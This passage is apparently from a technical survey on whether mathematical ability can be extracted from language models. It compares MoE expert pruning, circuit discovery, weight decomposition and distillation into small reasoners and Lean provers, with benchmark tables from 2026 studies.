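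Removing more experts excludes more of the model's other abilities, but in this case it also damaged the target ability. With three-quarters of the experts removed, the general score fell to 0.39 and the biomedical score to 0.67.

When Yamaguchi and colleagues removed an eighth of the experts from the smaller GPT-OSS-20B, which has 32 per layer, the model lost about a third of its general performance. But *Towards Robust Calibration Dataset for Domain-General Mixture of Experts Pruning* (2026) reports that, with general calibration text, GPT-OSS can lose about half its experts and still match the unpruned model, with a similar pattern in every subject. The tests differ, so the comparison is rough, but it again suggests that the calibration text determines which abilities decline.

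### Whether the agent ability is gone

A score of 3.5% on operating-system tasks is only indirect evidence that the model has lost the non-mathematical knowledge that extraction is meant to exclude. In these tasks, the model issues commands on a Linux machine and reads the results over several turns. It can fail because it has lost the relevant knowledge, or because it writes commands in the wrong format, repeats itself or never finishes. Dong and colleagues give no breakdown of the failures.

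Some of the evidence points to lost skill. A half chosen on agent tasks scored 37.9%, so the missing experts matter. The mathematics half also solved 46.1% of the programming problems, which rules out a general breakdown.

But unusable output can produce very low scores in these experiments. With only a random quarter of its experts, DeepSeek-R1 scored 26.1% on GPQA-Diamond, about the same as guessing. It scored zero on the medical questions, where guessing would score at least 20%, so it was failing to give answers at all. Yamaguchi and colleagues also saw general summaries become repetitive after heavy biomedical pruning, while standard measures of summary quality barely changed.

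Deleting very little can have the same effect. He, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Less is MoE*, zeroed 12 of the 1.35 million neurons in the experts of Qwen1.5-MoE. GSM8K accuracy fell from 35.9% to 0.8%, while the average on multiple-choice knowledge tests fell only from 59.8% to 56.7%. Without the 12 neurons, the model echoed its input or wrote garbled text, so the GSM8K result doesn't show that they held the model's mathematics. They had unusually large activations, and zeroing them cut the middle layers' attention to the first token of the text by about 70%. That attention normally helps to keep long generation stable. The model could still answer multiple-choice questions because picking a letter takes only one token.

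The format of the calibration examples may contribute too. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) listed the most important neurons in six models for several kinds of text in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*. Two samples with the same subject and format shared 61 to 67% of these neurons on average, while free-form and multiple-choice samples on the same subject shared only 35%. The 25 AIME calibration solutions contain no shell commands or output from them, so EASY-EP could easily delete the experts that handle text in that format while keeping much of the knowledge behind it.

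Recovery training gives another reason for doubt. *Half the Experts, All the Code* (Jha, 2026) extracted coding specialists from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Keeping a quarter of the experts raised perplexity on general chat, which is lower when a model predicts text better, from 5.2 to 30.9. Jha then fine-tuned the model on 1,863 answers from the source model, adjusting the router, the attention layers and the shared expert but not the remaining routed experts. Perplexity on general chat fell to 9.4.

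About 30% of the prompts were general, so some of the recovery came from training directly on the lost material, but most of the measured damage disappeared without restoring any deleted experts. Perplexity is weak evidence of ability. Jha found that a random half of the same model predicted code better than the full model but solved only 31% of a set of programming tasks, compared with the full model's 89%. The chat ability may therefore have recovered less than the perplexity results indicate.

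The agent collapse probably reflects some lost skill but mostly broken output. Training had apparently removed Goedel-Prover-V2's tool calling, yet 100 examples restored most of it. The 3.5% therefore can't be counted as exclusion until someone has fine-tuned the mathematics half on a few agent tasks.

### Deleting the mathematics-specific experts

Dong and colleagues also tested the reverse cut. For each of mathematics, programming and science, they listed the 128 experts per layer with the highest total gate values, then deleted those that appeared only on the mathematics list. AIME accuracy fell by 9.8 points, from 77.1% to 67.3% (R = 0.87). Science accuracy fell by 1.7 points and programming accuracy rose by 2.0. When they used EASY-EP scores to make the lists, AIME accuracy fell by only 4.4 points, perhaps because those lists overlap more, so fewer experts were deleted.

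So DeepSeek-R1 can do most of its mathematics without the experts that rank high only in mathematics. It relies on experts that rank high in several subjects, on the attention layers and shared experts, and perhaps on lower-ranked experts that can fill in. An extracted model has to keep much of what these components do, even though they are also used for other subjects.

This result need not conflict with that of Christ and colleagues, who ruined dense models' mathematical ability by zeroing the few weights specific to it, because an expert is a much coarser unit than a weight. An expert that ranks high in both mathematics and science stays in the model under the reverse cut, along with any weights inside it that are needed only for mathematics.

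Favouring subject-specific experts when choosing what to keep is disastrous. Jha tried ranking experts by the ratio

S = F_code / (F_general + ε)

where F is an expert's average contribution per token on each kind of text and ε is a small constant. Keeping the half of Qwen3.6's experts with the highest ratios left it solving 20% of the programming tasks, while keeping the half with the largest contributions on code left it at 90%. The ratio throws out experts that contribute heavily to everything, including syntax and formatting. In a second model, Gemma-4-26B-A4B, the same ranking was less destructive but still reduced the score from 93% to 64%. A contrast with other subjects would be the obvious way to make a mathematical extraction more selective, and for whole experts it seems to remove the wrong ones.

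### Translation as a comparison case

The most thorough extraction of a single skill by pruning experts is for translation. In *Extracting Small Translation Specialists from LLMs by Aggressively Pruning Experts*, Martin, Bandarkar and Peng (2026) started with GPT-OSS-20B, which uses four of the 32 experts in each layer to process a token. They ranked experts by routing mass, the average weight the router gives an expert while the model translates. They also kept more experts in the layers where routing differs most between English and the other language.

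For the heavier cuts, they trained the pruned model on 10,000 translations written by the source model. The scores below come from xCOMET, an automatic measure of translation quality that runs from 0 to 1. Each score is an average over translations to and from English for five languages.

| Experts removed | Parameters left | Score without training | Score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 20.9 billion | 0.942 | – |
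| 50% | 11.4 billion | 0.930 | – |
| 69% | 7.8 billion | 0.859 | 0.904 |
| 75% | 6.6 billion | – | 0.902 |
| 87.5% | 4.2 billion | fails on every input | 0.871 |

Calibration used German, Japanese, Egyptian Arabic and Bengali, but the pruned models also translated Russian, Spanish and Mandarin well. This suggests that the kept experts serve translation in general, not just particular language pairs. Judging from the model sizes, about 1.8 billion parameters lie outside the routed experts. These parameters make up over two-fifths of the smallest version, and pruning has not made them any more specialized.

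To test whether translation needs the experts with the highest routing mass, Martin and colleagues deleted those experts first. Translation collapsed sooner than under random deletion, so the highest-ranked experts matter as a group. This result need not contradict the reverse cut in DeepSeek-R1, because the two tests deleted different experts. Dong and colleagues spared every expert that ranked high in another subject, while Martin and colleagues deleted the highest-ranked experts whether or not other subjects needed them. The deletion that ruined translation might also have ruined mathematics, so it shows that the experts are necessary for translation but not that they are specific to it.

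The translation models meet the sufficiency requirement very well, but whether they exclude other abilities is unknown, because Martin and colleagues evaluated only translation. They also found that heavily pruned models often failed by looping or writing malformed output, though the translations they did produce could still be good. They think recovery training mainly restored stable behaviour. If the ability to translate did survive pruning in this way, unwanted abilities may have survived too.

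Translation is also an easier case than mathematics in one respect. The source sentence contains most of what a translator needs, whereas solving a competition problem requires a long chain of new steps.

### The dispute over specialisation

Deleting whole experts can separate mathematics cleanly only if the experts specialize by subject. Researchers disagree about how much they do so in ordinary models, which, unlike models such as EMO, are not trained to make their experts separable.

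The sceptics have two main arguments. Wang, Xu and colleagues (*The Illusion of Specialization*, 2026) studied routing in three models on academic questions from nine subject areas. They found a "standing committee" of two to five experts per layer that receives up to 70% of the router's total weight whatever the subject. When they compared the lists of top experts for two subjects, on average 87% of the experts on either list were on both. But they normally recorded the routing at the last token of the question. In a multiple-choice prompt, that token is probably much the same in every subject, so the overlap may be exaggerated.

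They also switched off the committee in one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite at a time. In the three layers they highlight, correct answers fell from 39% to between 3 and 12%, and the share of questions with no answer rose from 3% to between 36 and 38%. They did not switch off other experts for comparison.

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) argue in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* that different subjects often use different experts because of how the model represents those subjects, not because of the experts themselves. The router scores experts by multiplying a token's residual stream by a fixed matrix, so tokens with similar residual streams must get similar experts. A subject therefore gets its own experts only to the extent that the model represents it separately. They also found that the experts a model uses while reading a prompt poorly predict the ones it uses while answering.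 This fits the EASY-EP result that problems without solutions make worse calibration text.

There is also good evidence that experts specialize by subject. In DeepSeek-R1, the 16 experts per layer with the highest gate values for mathematics, science and programming were largely different, though the top 128 overlapped more, especially in the early layers. *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) describes even narrower specialists, including experts for Java, web pages and geometry. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) takes a middle position, that experts carry out precise operations, such as joining word fragments or enforcing a format, and that many of these operations are specific to one subject but make up only part of it.

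Zhou and colleagues offer the most convincing reconciliation, because they examined individual neurons within the experts. They scored each neuron by its activation, the size of its output weights and the router's weight for its expert, then took the top 6.25% for each kind of text. Two samples of the same kind shared 58 to 74% of these neurons, while samples of different kinds shared 15 to 24%. Neurons used for only one kind of text were concentrated in 13 to 23% of the experts, but those experts also held important neurons for other subjects. Subjects use fairly distinct neurons but share experts, so removing or keeping a whole expert affects several subjects at once.

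Early evidence suggests that selecting neurons across all the experts may not separate mathematics from a model's other abilities. He and colleagues removed half the neurons from the experts of Qwen1.5-MoE, using 128 GSM8K problems to decide which mattered. The pruned model kept its mathematics much better than models that had lost half their experts, but it also kept its programming, general knowledge and Chinese.

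## Extracting the circuits that do the mathematics

A circuit is a set of components and connections that carries out one identifiable computation inside a model. Pruning scores rate each component separately, but circuit researchers also study how components work together. For example, they look for the attention head that brings the second number of a sum to the position where the model produces the answer, and the neurons that use it there. A model assembled from known circuits would be easier to trust than one made of whatever parts remain after pruning, because an engineer could say what each part is for.

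### How researchers find a circuit

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, looked for the arithmetic circuits of four models, including Llama3-8B. Their procedure is typical:

1. Take a prompt that the model answers correctly, such as "226 − 68 =", and a second prompt with a different answer, such as "21 + 17 =".
2. Run the model on the second prompt and store the output of every attention head and MLP.
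3. Run the model on the first prompt, but swap in one of the stored outputs. This is called activation patching.
4. Measure how far the swap moves the model from 158 towards 38.
5. Repeat for every component, average over many pairs of prompts, and keep the components with the largest effects.

The measure in step 4 is

E = ½ [ (P\*(r′) − P(r′)) / P(r′) + (P(r) − P\*(r)) / P\*(r) ]

where r is the answer to the first prompt, r′ is the answer to the second, and P and P\* are the model's probabilities before and after the swap. If a swap halves the probability of 158 and triples that of 38, E is ½(2 + 1) = 1.5. A finer version, path patching, changes only what one component passes to another, so it scores connections.

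The next step is to check that the kept part reproduces the behaviour. Nikankin and colleagues replaced the output of every component outside the circuit with its average over arithmetic prompts, then calculated the circuit's faithfulness:

F(c) = (NL(c) − NL(∅)) / (NL(M) − NL(∅))

NL is the score the model gives the correct answer, divided by the highest score it gives any token. M is the whole model, c is the model with everything outside the circuit averaged, and ∅ is the model with everything averaged. In Llama3-8B the circuit reached 0.96. This doesn't mean it gets 96% of sums right, because NL can be high even when the model answers wrongly. For example, if the correct answer scores 19 and the model's top answer is a wrong one that scores 20, NL is 0.95.

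To test completeness, the experimenter instead replaces the circuit's activations with their averages and leaves the rest of the model running. If the model can still do the sums, the search has missed a second mechanism. Standard methods can easily miss one because, as *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out, they average the scores over all examples and return one circuit, even if the model solves half the examples one way and half another. Omitting a backup mechanism from the extracted model does harm only on problems that the backup alone could solve.

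### From a circuit to a model that runs alone

A circuit that still works when the outputs of all other components are replaced with their averages is not yet a standalone model. The rest of the network is still in memory, and software overwrites its outputs after they are computed, so the patched model is as large as the original and usually slower.

The components outside the circuit are simple to remove in principle, because every component adds its output to the residual stream. Setting a component's output to zero is the same as deleting it, and setting it to its average is the same as replacing it with a fixed list of numbers. But those numbers can give the circuit information about the prompt. Nikankin and colleagues averaged separately at each position, over prompts that all consist of a number, an operator, a number and an equals sign, so the averages can supply the information that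 the prompt is a calculation and that the answer comes next. They would be wrong for a word problem, or even for a calculation with three numbers.

García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2025), in *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*, did produce standalone models. They started with GPT-2 Small, an early language model with 124 million parameters, and went through its components from the last layer to the first. At each one they asked whether

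KL(f ‖ g′) − KL(f ‖ g) < α

Here f is the original model, g is the model as pruned so far, and g′ is g with one more component replaced by its average. KL measures how much a model's predictions differ from the original's. If the replacement increased KL by less than the threshold α, they made it permanent. They did no further training and used only 150 to 250 examples per task.

The first task was to give the third letter of an acronym, such as "O" after "The Chief Executive Officer (CE". The second was to name the right person, such as "Mary" after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The third was to pick a later year, which means any number above 32 after "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". The figures are averages over five runs.

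| Task | Deleted parts | Accuracy | Parameters removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acronym | attention heads only | 99.9% | 33% |
| Acronym | heads and MLPs | 78.6% | 64% |
| Right person | attention heads only | 100% | 29% |
| Right person | heads and MLPs | 96.5% | 72% |
| Later year | attention heads only | 100% | 33% |
| Later year | heads and MLPs | 99.8% | 83% |

The last column leaves out the embeddings, which hold nearly a third of GPT-2 Small's parameters. With them included, the largest reduction is about 57%. García-Carrasco and colleagues also report much faster inference, as expected with most of the computation gone.

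These models probably exclude much of what the original model could do. One version of the acronym model kept only two of the original 144 attention heads and still scored 100%, and a network with two heads has very little ability to combine information from different words. But García-Carrasco and colleagues tested each model only on its own task, and the remaining MLPs may still contain facts.

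The fixed averages also seem to matter a lot. When the researchers replaced deleted parts of the acronym model with zeros instead, they could remove only about 20% of the parameters before accuracy collapsed. The smallest later-year model contained only a quarter of the attention heads that earlier researchers had identified by hand in that circuit. García-Carrasco and colleagues suggest that some of the missing heads contributed little, while others gave nearly the same output on every example, so a constant could replace them. A constant is good enough when every prompt follows the same sentence pattern, but mathematics problems don't share one.

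### How language models do arithmetic

In the circuit that Nikankin and colleagues found in Llama3-8B, a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position, and the MLPs in the second half of the network produce the answer there. About 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) are enough for those MLPs to do this. The whole circuit is larger than 1.5% because neurons are selected only in the middle and late layers.

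Most of these neurons follow crude rules. One is active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond to even results, or to one of the two inputs falling in a certain range. No single rule identifies the correct answer, 158, but it satisfies more of the rules than any other number. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", and they matched 91% of the top neurons for each operator to at least one type of rule.

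Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, describe something much more like an algorithm. They studied sums of numbers from 0 to 99 in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, and found that the residual stream represents a number a approximately as

helix(a) = C · [ a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), … ]   for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

where C is a fixed matrix. Each T works like a clock face with T hours. To add 37 and 45 on the ten-hour clock, the model starts at 7 and turns by 5, which brings it to 2, the last digit of the answer. On the hundred-hour clock it reaches 82. The first term, which simply grows with a, helps to separate 82 from 182.

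In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the helices for the two numbers being added to the last position. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine them into the helix for the sum, and later MLPs turn that into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark checked this by replacing the real activation with the fitted helix. The helix had about 95% of the real activation's effect when the task was subtracting 23 from a number, but only about 66% when it was multiplying by 1.5, so the model must represent something about numbers that the helix leaves out.

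The two accounts can be reconciled. A neuron that responds to even results is tracking the result's position on a two-hour clock, and one that responds to results between 150 and 180 is tracking its approximate position on the number line. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) is consistent with this. It describes separate circuits in Llama 3 8B for the units, tens and hundreds digits, and finds the even-number neuron in the units circuit and a neuron for results from 900 to 999 in the hundreds circuit. The analysis was small and exploratory, but it suggests that the heuristics are parts of a more orderly procedure.

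Anthropic's attribution graphs of 2025 cover larger models and many more behaviours. The method replaces the MLPs with a trained substitute whose parts are easier to interpret, and traces how those parts influence one another on a given prompt. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) says that the method works on production models, but that it doesn't fully explain which tokens attention heads attend to and needs a new graph for each prompt to give a clean picture. The method is also a poor starting point for extraction, because the graph describes the substitute and doesn't identify weights in the original model that an engineer could keep.

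### Circuits for several steps of reasoning

Circuit research has come closest to proof with small logic puzzles. *A Implies B* (2024) studies puzzles with five variables, such as "A or B implies C. D implies E. A is true. B is false. D is true. What is the truth value of C?" The model has to write a short proof that begins with "A is true". To write even the first word, it has to find the right rule and then the right fact. In Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-2-27B, one group of attention heads finds the rule, a second moves it to where the model uses it, a third looks up the facts, and a fourth picks the answer.

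The paper doesn't use GSM8K because patching needs pairs of prompts that differ in one controlled respect, and word problems vary too much in wording and structure to supply them. This also limits extraction, since a method that requires such pairs can only find the mathematics that can be expressed in them.

Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026) studied longer chains of inference in *Revealing Algorithmic Deductive Circuits for Logical Reasoning*. Their puzzles have 8 to 18 rules and facts, and the model writes out each inference. In four models with about 4 to 14 billion parameters, they identified the attention heads that choose a premise, decide whether another premise is needed, and choose a rule. Deleting these heads, about 3% of the total, reduced the accuracy of the written steps almost to zero, while deleting the same number of random heads reduced it far less. The models still wrote in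 the right format after the identified heads were deleted, but their reasoning was wrong.

That experiment shows that the heads are necessary, but not that they are sufficient, because Nguyen and colleagues didn't run them alone and left the MLPs out of the search. In this respect, the heads are much like the math-specific weights that Christ and colleagues found.

The largest mathematical tasks for which an isolated circuit passes a sufficiency test thus appear to be two-number arithmetic, with inputs and results up to 1,000, and the first step of a five-variable logic proof. The most mathematical circuit that runs as a separate model is the one that picks a later year. All of these tasks are far easier than a typical GSM8K problem.

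A faithful circuit may also reproduce a bad method. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, reports that models doing arithmetic without written steps often ignore the order of the numbers, even where it matters. A circuit extracted from such a model could score well on addition but confuse 3 − 8 with 8 − 3.

### Training models to have small circuits

Circuits in ordinary models are large and tangled, so Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to have small ones. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained nonzero. They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple choices between two possible next tokens, such as whether to end a string with a single or a double quotation mark.

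For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that kept the error below a set level when every other part of the network was fixed at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted code equally well. Fixing only the circuit's parts at their averages severely damaged performance, so the circuits were both sufficient and necessary. The circuit for quotation marks uses two neurons and one attention head, which have 41 connections to the rest of the network. The task needs only nine of them.

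Another circuit detects whether a list is nested inside another list. It averages an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text and compares the average with a threshold. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute the average and cause errors, and the full model did fail on long lists, as did dense models of similar ability. Users of an extracted mathematics model would want to predict its failures from its mechanism in this way, but so far this has worked only for tasks about as hard as counting brackets.

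Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues expect that sparse models will probably never reach the frontier. The researchers also trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with small translators between the two. Changing the "type of quotation mark" signal in the sparse model changed the dense model's output as expected. This method helps explain the dense model but doesn't extract any part of it.

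A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that people can explain a substantial fraction of the surviving weights individually, unlike those in dense models. It also notes that the same weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each. An explanation of a weight's role in mathematics may therefore miss what it does elsewhere.

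### Splitting the weights of an existing model

Weight decomposition tries to get similar benefits without training a sparse model from scratch. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, approximate a weight matrix W by a product of two matrices that consist mostly of zeros:

W ≈ AB, so that hW ≈ Σᵢ zᵢ Bᵢ   with zᵢ = h · Aᵢ

Here h is the input, Aᵢ is a column of A, and Bᵢ is a row of B. Each unit i combines a few numbers from the input into a single number zᵢ and writes to a few places in the output. An experimenter can keep some units and fix the others at their averages, or do the reverse, as with neurons.

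When Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 Small in this way, with 32% as many nonzero weights, the errors added up and the loss was 3.90. Fine-tuning the remaining weights reduced it to 3.44. A sparse model of the same size, trained from scratch on about 140 times as much text, reached 3.45. Removing the decomposed model's circuits harmed performance on all four test tasks, but removing the supposed circuits from the model trained from scratch did almost no harm, or even helped, on two of them. Yan and colleagues replaced only one matrix in Qwen3.5-27B, a much larger model.

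Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, try to find the units that the model itself uses. Their method, VPD, splits each weight matrix into a sum of very simple matrices, called components, and trains this split so that the model needs as few of them as possible for each token. In a language model with 67 million parameters, they found about 10,000 components in use, with an average of 205 needed per token. In the attention layers, a component usually spans several heads, which suggests that whole heads are the wrong units to delete.

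Running the model on only the components it supposedly needs raises its loss substantially. The last column of the table shows how much of the original training would produce a model with the same loss.

| Components switched on | Loss | Share of original training |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All components | 2.72 | 82% |
| The needed ones and random amounts of the others | 2.84 | 27% |
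| Only those with any importance for the token | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only those with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

By this measure, the parts that VPD marks as unneeded account for most of what the model gained from training. Bushnaq and colleagues also used an optimiser to find the most harmful way to switch these components partly on or off. After 20 optimisation steps, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.83, and the altered model's text still made some sense. After 320 steps, the divergence was 40, and the predictions had little to do with the original ones. They argue that a good decomposition need not survive every such attack, but it is hard to call components irrelevant if they can ruin the output.

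Extraction is also difficult because the set of 205 components changes from token to token, and a mathematics model has to keep every component that any step of any solution might need. If different steps use different components, 2% per token could add up to a large part of the network.

Researchers have begun to apply the method to larger models. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) reports decompositions of GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B. But Yan and colleagues left the original version of VPD out of their circuit comparison because, when they tried it on a single matrix of GPT-2 Small, it didn't match the model closely enough.

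### Many circuits or one algorithm

Better tools can find separate circuits only if the model has them. Michaud and colleagues left open whether general ability is a collection of task-specific circuits or a single algorithm. If it is a single algorithm, an extracted model would need that algorithm to be as good at mathematics as the original, and the algorithm would also make it good at other things.

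The arithmetic results favour a collection over a single algorithm. In Llama3-8B, roughly 45% of the neurons important for each operator matter only for that operator, so even addition and multiplication are partly separate. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which deleting arithmetic neurons ruined arithmetic but left many other abilities comparatively unharmed. VPD's small number of components per token is also consistent with a collection, although a single algorithm could use different components at different steps.

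Evidence for shared components comes mainly from studies of longer reasoning. When Nguyen and colleagues deleted all their deduction heads, accuracy on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, fell clearly more than after random deletion. Many of those heads also served more than one part of the deduction. In DeepSeek-R1, deleting the experts that ranked high only for mathematics left most of the model's mathematical ability intact.

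Pruning also tends to damage mathematics first. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) reports that zeroing 70% of the weights of Qwen3-8B-Base reduced its GSM8K score from 87.6% to 28.1%, while its recall of facts declined more gradually. In one example, the pruned model still wrote correct-looking arithmetic but left out a step of the problem. This may hint that keeping track of a solution draws on much of the network, but the length of the answers could explain the decline just as well.

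The circuits that do mathematics can probably be only partly separated from the rest of a language model. *A Implies B* reports that the language models it tested tend to reuse the same groups of attention heads for different parts of an argument. Three-layer networks trained only on the paper's logic puzzles solved them almost perfectly, but their mechanisms were much harder to separate. General training therefore seems to produce both reusable routines, such as finding the relevant rule, and narrow ones, such as recognising an even sum. Extraction could leave out the narrow routines for other subjects and many of their facts, but it would have to keep the reusable routines, which probably serve chemistry problems as well as proofs.

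## Distilling mathematical skill into a small model

In distillation, an engineer trains a second model (the student) to imitate the source model (the teacher) on mathematics, and then runs the student alone. This avoids having to find the parts of the source model that do mathematics. In tests by Michaud and colleagues, distillation needed more data than pruning to produce a model of a given size and skill. However, distillation can produce models that solve competition problems and are hundreds of times smaller than the largest general models.

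### Two ways to imitate a teacher

The student can copy the teacher's output probabilities. At each position in a text, a language model gives every possible next token v a score z_v, and turns the scores into probabilities:

p^τ(v) = exp(z_v / τ) / Σᵤ exp(z_u / τ)

The temperature τ is normally 1, and raising it evens out the probabilities. Suppose that after "12 × 30 = 3" the teacher gives "6" a score of 5, "9" a score of 2 and "0" a score of 1, and ignore all other tokens. The probabilities are then 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7% at a temperature of 1, but 73.6%, 16.4% and 10.0% at a temperature of 2. The student learns more about the teacher's second and third choices at the higher temperature. Training minimises the average over all positions of

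L = τ² · Σᵥ p_T^τ(v) · log[ p_T^τ(v) / p_S^τ(v) ]

where p_T and p_S are the probabilities of the teacher and the student. The sum is the KL divergence between them, and the factor τ² makes up for the weaker gradients at high temperatures. Engineers often keep only the teacher's most likely tokens at each position, because storing probabilities for a whole vocabulary takes a lot of space.

Alternatively, the engineer can train the student on the teacher's written solutions. The teacher solves many problems, the engineer discards the solutions with wrong answers, and the student learns to predict the remaining text. The loss for each token y that the teacher wrote is −log p_S(y). With unlimited unfiltered text sampled at a temperature of 1, this loss has the same minimum as the KL loss. But the student trains on only one token at each position, so it learns less from the same amount of text.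 Still, the engineer needs only the text, which any model that answers questions will provide.

### Where the student starts

The student's abilities outside mathematics depend mostly on its initial weights. Most developers start from a pretrained model that can already read English and write code, so distillation only has to add the mathematics. The pretrained model also has knowledge of biology and computer security, which may remain after distillation even if the teacher's outputs never mention either subject.

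A student model with random initial weights starts with no abilities, so it can learn only from its training data. This comes much closer to excluding other abilities by default. But the data must also teach the student to read, and text that teaches reading also teaches facts.

### Small mathematical reasoners

Limite, a model with 1.04 billion parameters, is the best example of a student trained from randomly initialized weights. Prignano, Cirillo and colleagues (2026) pretrained it on 236 billion tokens, as described in *Limite 1B*. Problems with solutions made up 46% of the text, synthetic textbooks and lessons 19%, and filtered web pages 35%. They included the web pages so that the model could understand problems written in different styles.

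They then used VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, to generate 5.5 million solutions, and trained Limite to match VibeThinker's 32 most likely tokens at each position. They kept a solution if it reached the known answer or if a second model judged it correct. They also removed solutions in which VibeThinker stopped reasoning and guessed, which they recognised by phrases such as "I'll just go with". Limite solved 17% of the 2026 AIME problems before distillation, with solutions limited to 8,192 tokens, and 82% afterwards, with a much higher limit. Further training, which included reinforcement learning and some solutions by larger Qwen models, raised this to 94%.

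The table compares Limite with two other small reasoners and two general models. HMMT is a competition for secondary-school students, the Apex Shortlist is a set of harder competition problems, and ArXivMath's questions come from recent research papers. A program can check all the answers. The scores come from Prignano and colleagues, who ran the tests themselves for every model except GLM 5.2.

| Model | Parameters | Starting point | AIME 2026 | HMMT Feb. 2026 | Apex Shortlist | ArXivMath |
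|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limite | 1 billion | random weights | 94.0% | 83.6% | 50.8% | 25.1% |
| VibeThinker-1.5B | 1.5 billion | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 70.9% | 47.3% | 10.8% | 18.1% |
| VibeThinker-3B | 3 billion | a coding model | 93.9% | 79.0% | 46.4% | 29.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9 billion | general model | 90.4% | 70.4% | 30.7% | 31.6% |
| GLM 5.2 | 753 billion | general model | 99.2% | 92.5% | 68.1% | 56.7% |

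Small reasoning models have improved quickly. *Tiny Model, Big Logic* (November 2025) presented VibeThinker-1.5B as the most capable model under 3 billion parameters and reported that it beat the original DeepSeek-R1 on three test sets. Limite is smaller than VibeThinker-1.5B and scores 23 points higher on the AIME. Limite does about as well as its teacher on the AIME and better on HMMT.

The gap between Limite and large models depends on the kind of mathematics. Limite is 5 points behind GLM 5.2 on the AIME but has less than half its score on research questions. GLM 5.2 dates from June 2026, so the newest general models are probably further ahead. Large models can also write complete prose proofs that meet competition standards. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built from three versions of the general model Nemotron 3 Ultra. The system scored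 30 of 42 points at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Limite comes closest of the small models to being mathematics-only, but it is not yet a Lean prover. Prignano and colleagues tested only its final answers, and they warn that it may struggle with structured proofs and with turning mathematics into formal code.

*VibeThinker-3B* (2026) proposes that the pattern arises because reasoning with checkable answers can be compressed into few parameters, while broad knowledge needs a large model. If so, extraction would be much easier, because a small student could hold the reasoning but not much knowledge of other subjects. The research questions fit this hypothesis because they require more knowledge of the literature than competition problems do. But the same limit would keep a small student from doing research mathematics. Small size also does not guarantee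 a narrow model. Qwen3.5-4B, a general model with 4 billion parameters, also scores about 90% on the AIME.

Prignano and colleagues say little about what Limite can do outside mathematics. Asked to explain photosynthesis in simple terms, it wrote about a cell dividing into two cells, each of which can divide again. They chose this example to illustrate a limitation and did not measure how often such failures occur. The answer suggests that Limite either lacks the knowledge or turns every request into a mathematics problem. Only the first would mean that the model has lost knowledge. Roughly 83 billion of its training tokens came from web pages that Prignano and colleagues describe as related to science and technology, so its training data probably included some chemistry.

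### Small Lean provers

Small Lean provers have improved quickly too, but they usually start from pretrained models. On miniF2F, the set of competition problems in Lean, a prover with 7 billion parameters solved 46.3% of the problems in July 2024, and another of the same size solved 78.2% a year later, according to the survey *From Solvers to Research* (2026).

Leang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Pythagoras-Prover*, reached 86.1% with 4 billion parameters, allowing 32 attempts per problem. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, with 671 billion parameters, solved 82.4% under the same limit. Leang and colleagues also trained a version with 32 billion parameters, which solved 89.8%. Both are based on Qwen models. The recipe has four stages:

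1. Translate problems from existing mathematics collections into Lean, have Goedel-Prover-V2 write two proofs of each, and keep the problem if Lean accepts at least one. With simplified variants of the failed problems and a set of harder ones, this gave about 800,000 examples.
2. Train the student on these proofs, from easy to hard.
3. Apply reinforcement learning, with a reward when Lean accepts a proof of the right statement.
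4. Have another model produce variants of the training problems, have the student prove them, and train it on its own proofs.

In the last stage, Leang and colleagues skipped the Lean check to save compute, and about 88% of the proofs in a sample were valid. They also tried training the 4-billion-parameter student on proofs written by a 32-billion-parameter model at this stage, but the training was unstable. Distillation from a stronger teacher is therefore not always the best way to improve a small prover.

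Small provers are far behind the best systems on harder problems. PutnamBench contains 672 problems from the Putnam competition. *Compile to Compress* (2026) reports that a prover with about 8 billion parameters solved 25 of them and one with about 32 billion solved 110. It describes these as the best results for their sizes in April 2026. The larger Pythagoras-Prover solved 93. The best system on the January 2026 leaderboard, as recorded in *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026), solved 668 at an average cost of $68 per problem. Part of the gap comes from elaborate proof search, so the gap overstates the difference between the underlying models.

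Leang and colleagues tested their provers only on Lean problems, so the provers may still have hidden abilities, like the tool calling in Goedel-Prover-V2.

### What mathematical training does to other abilities

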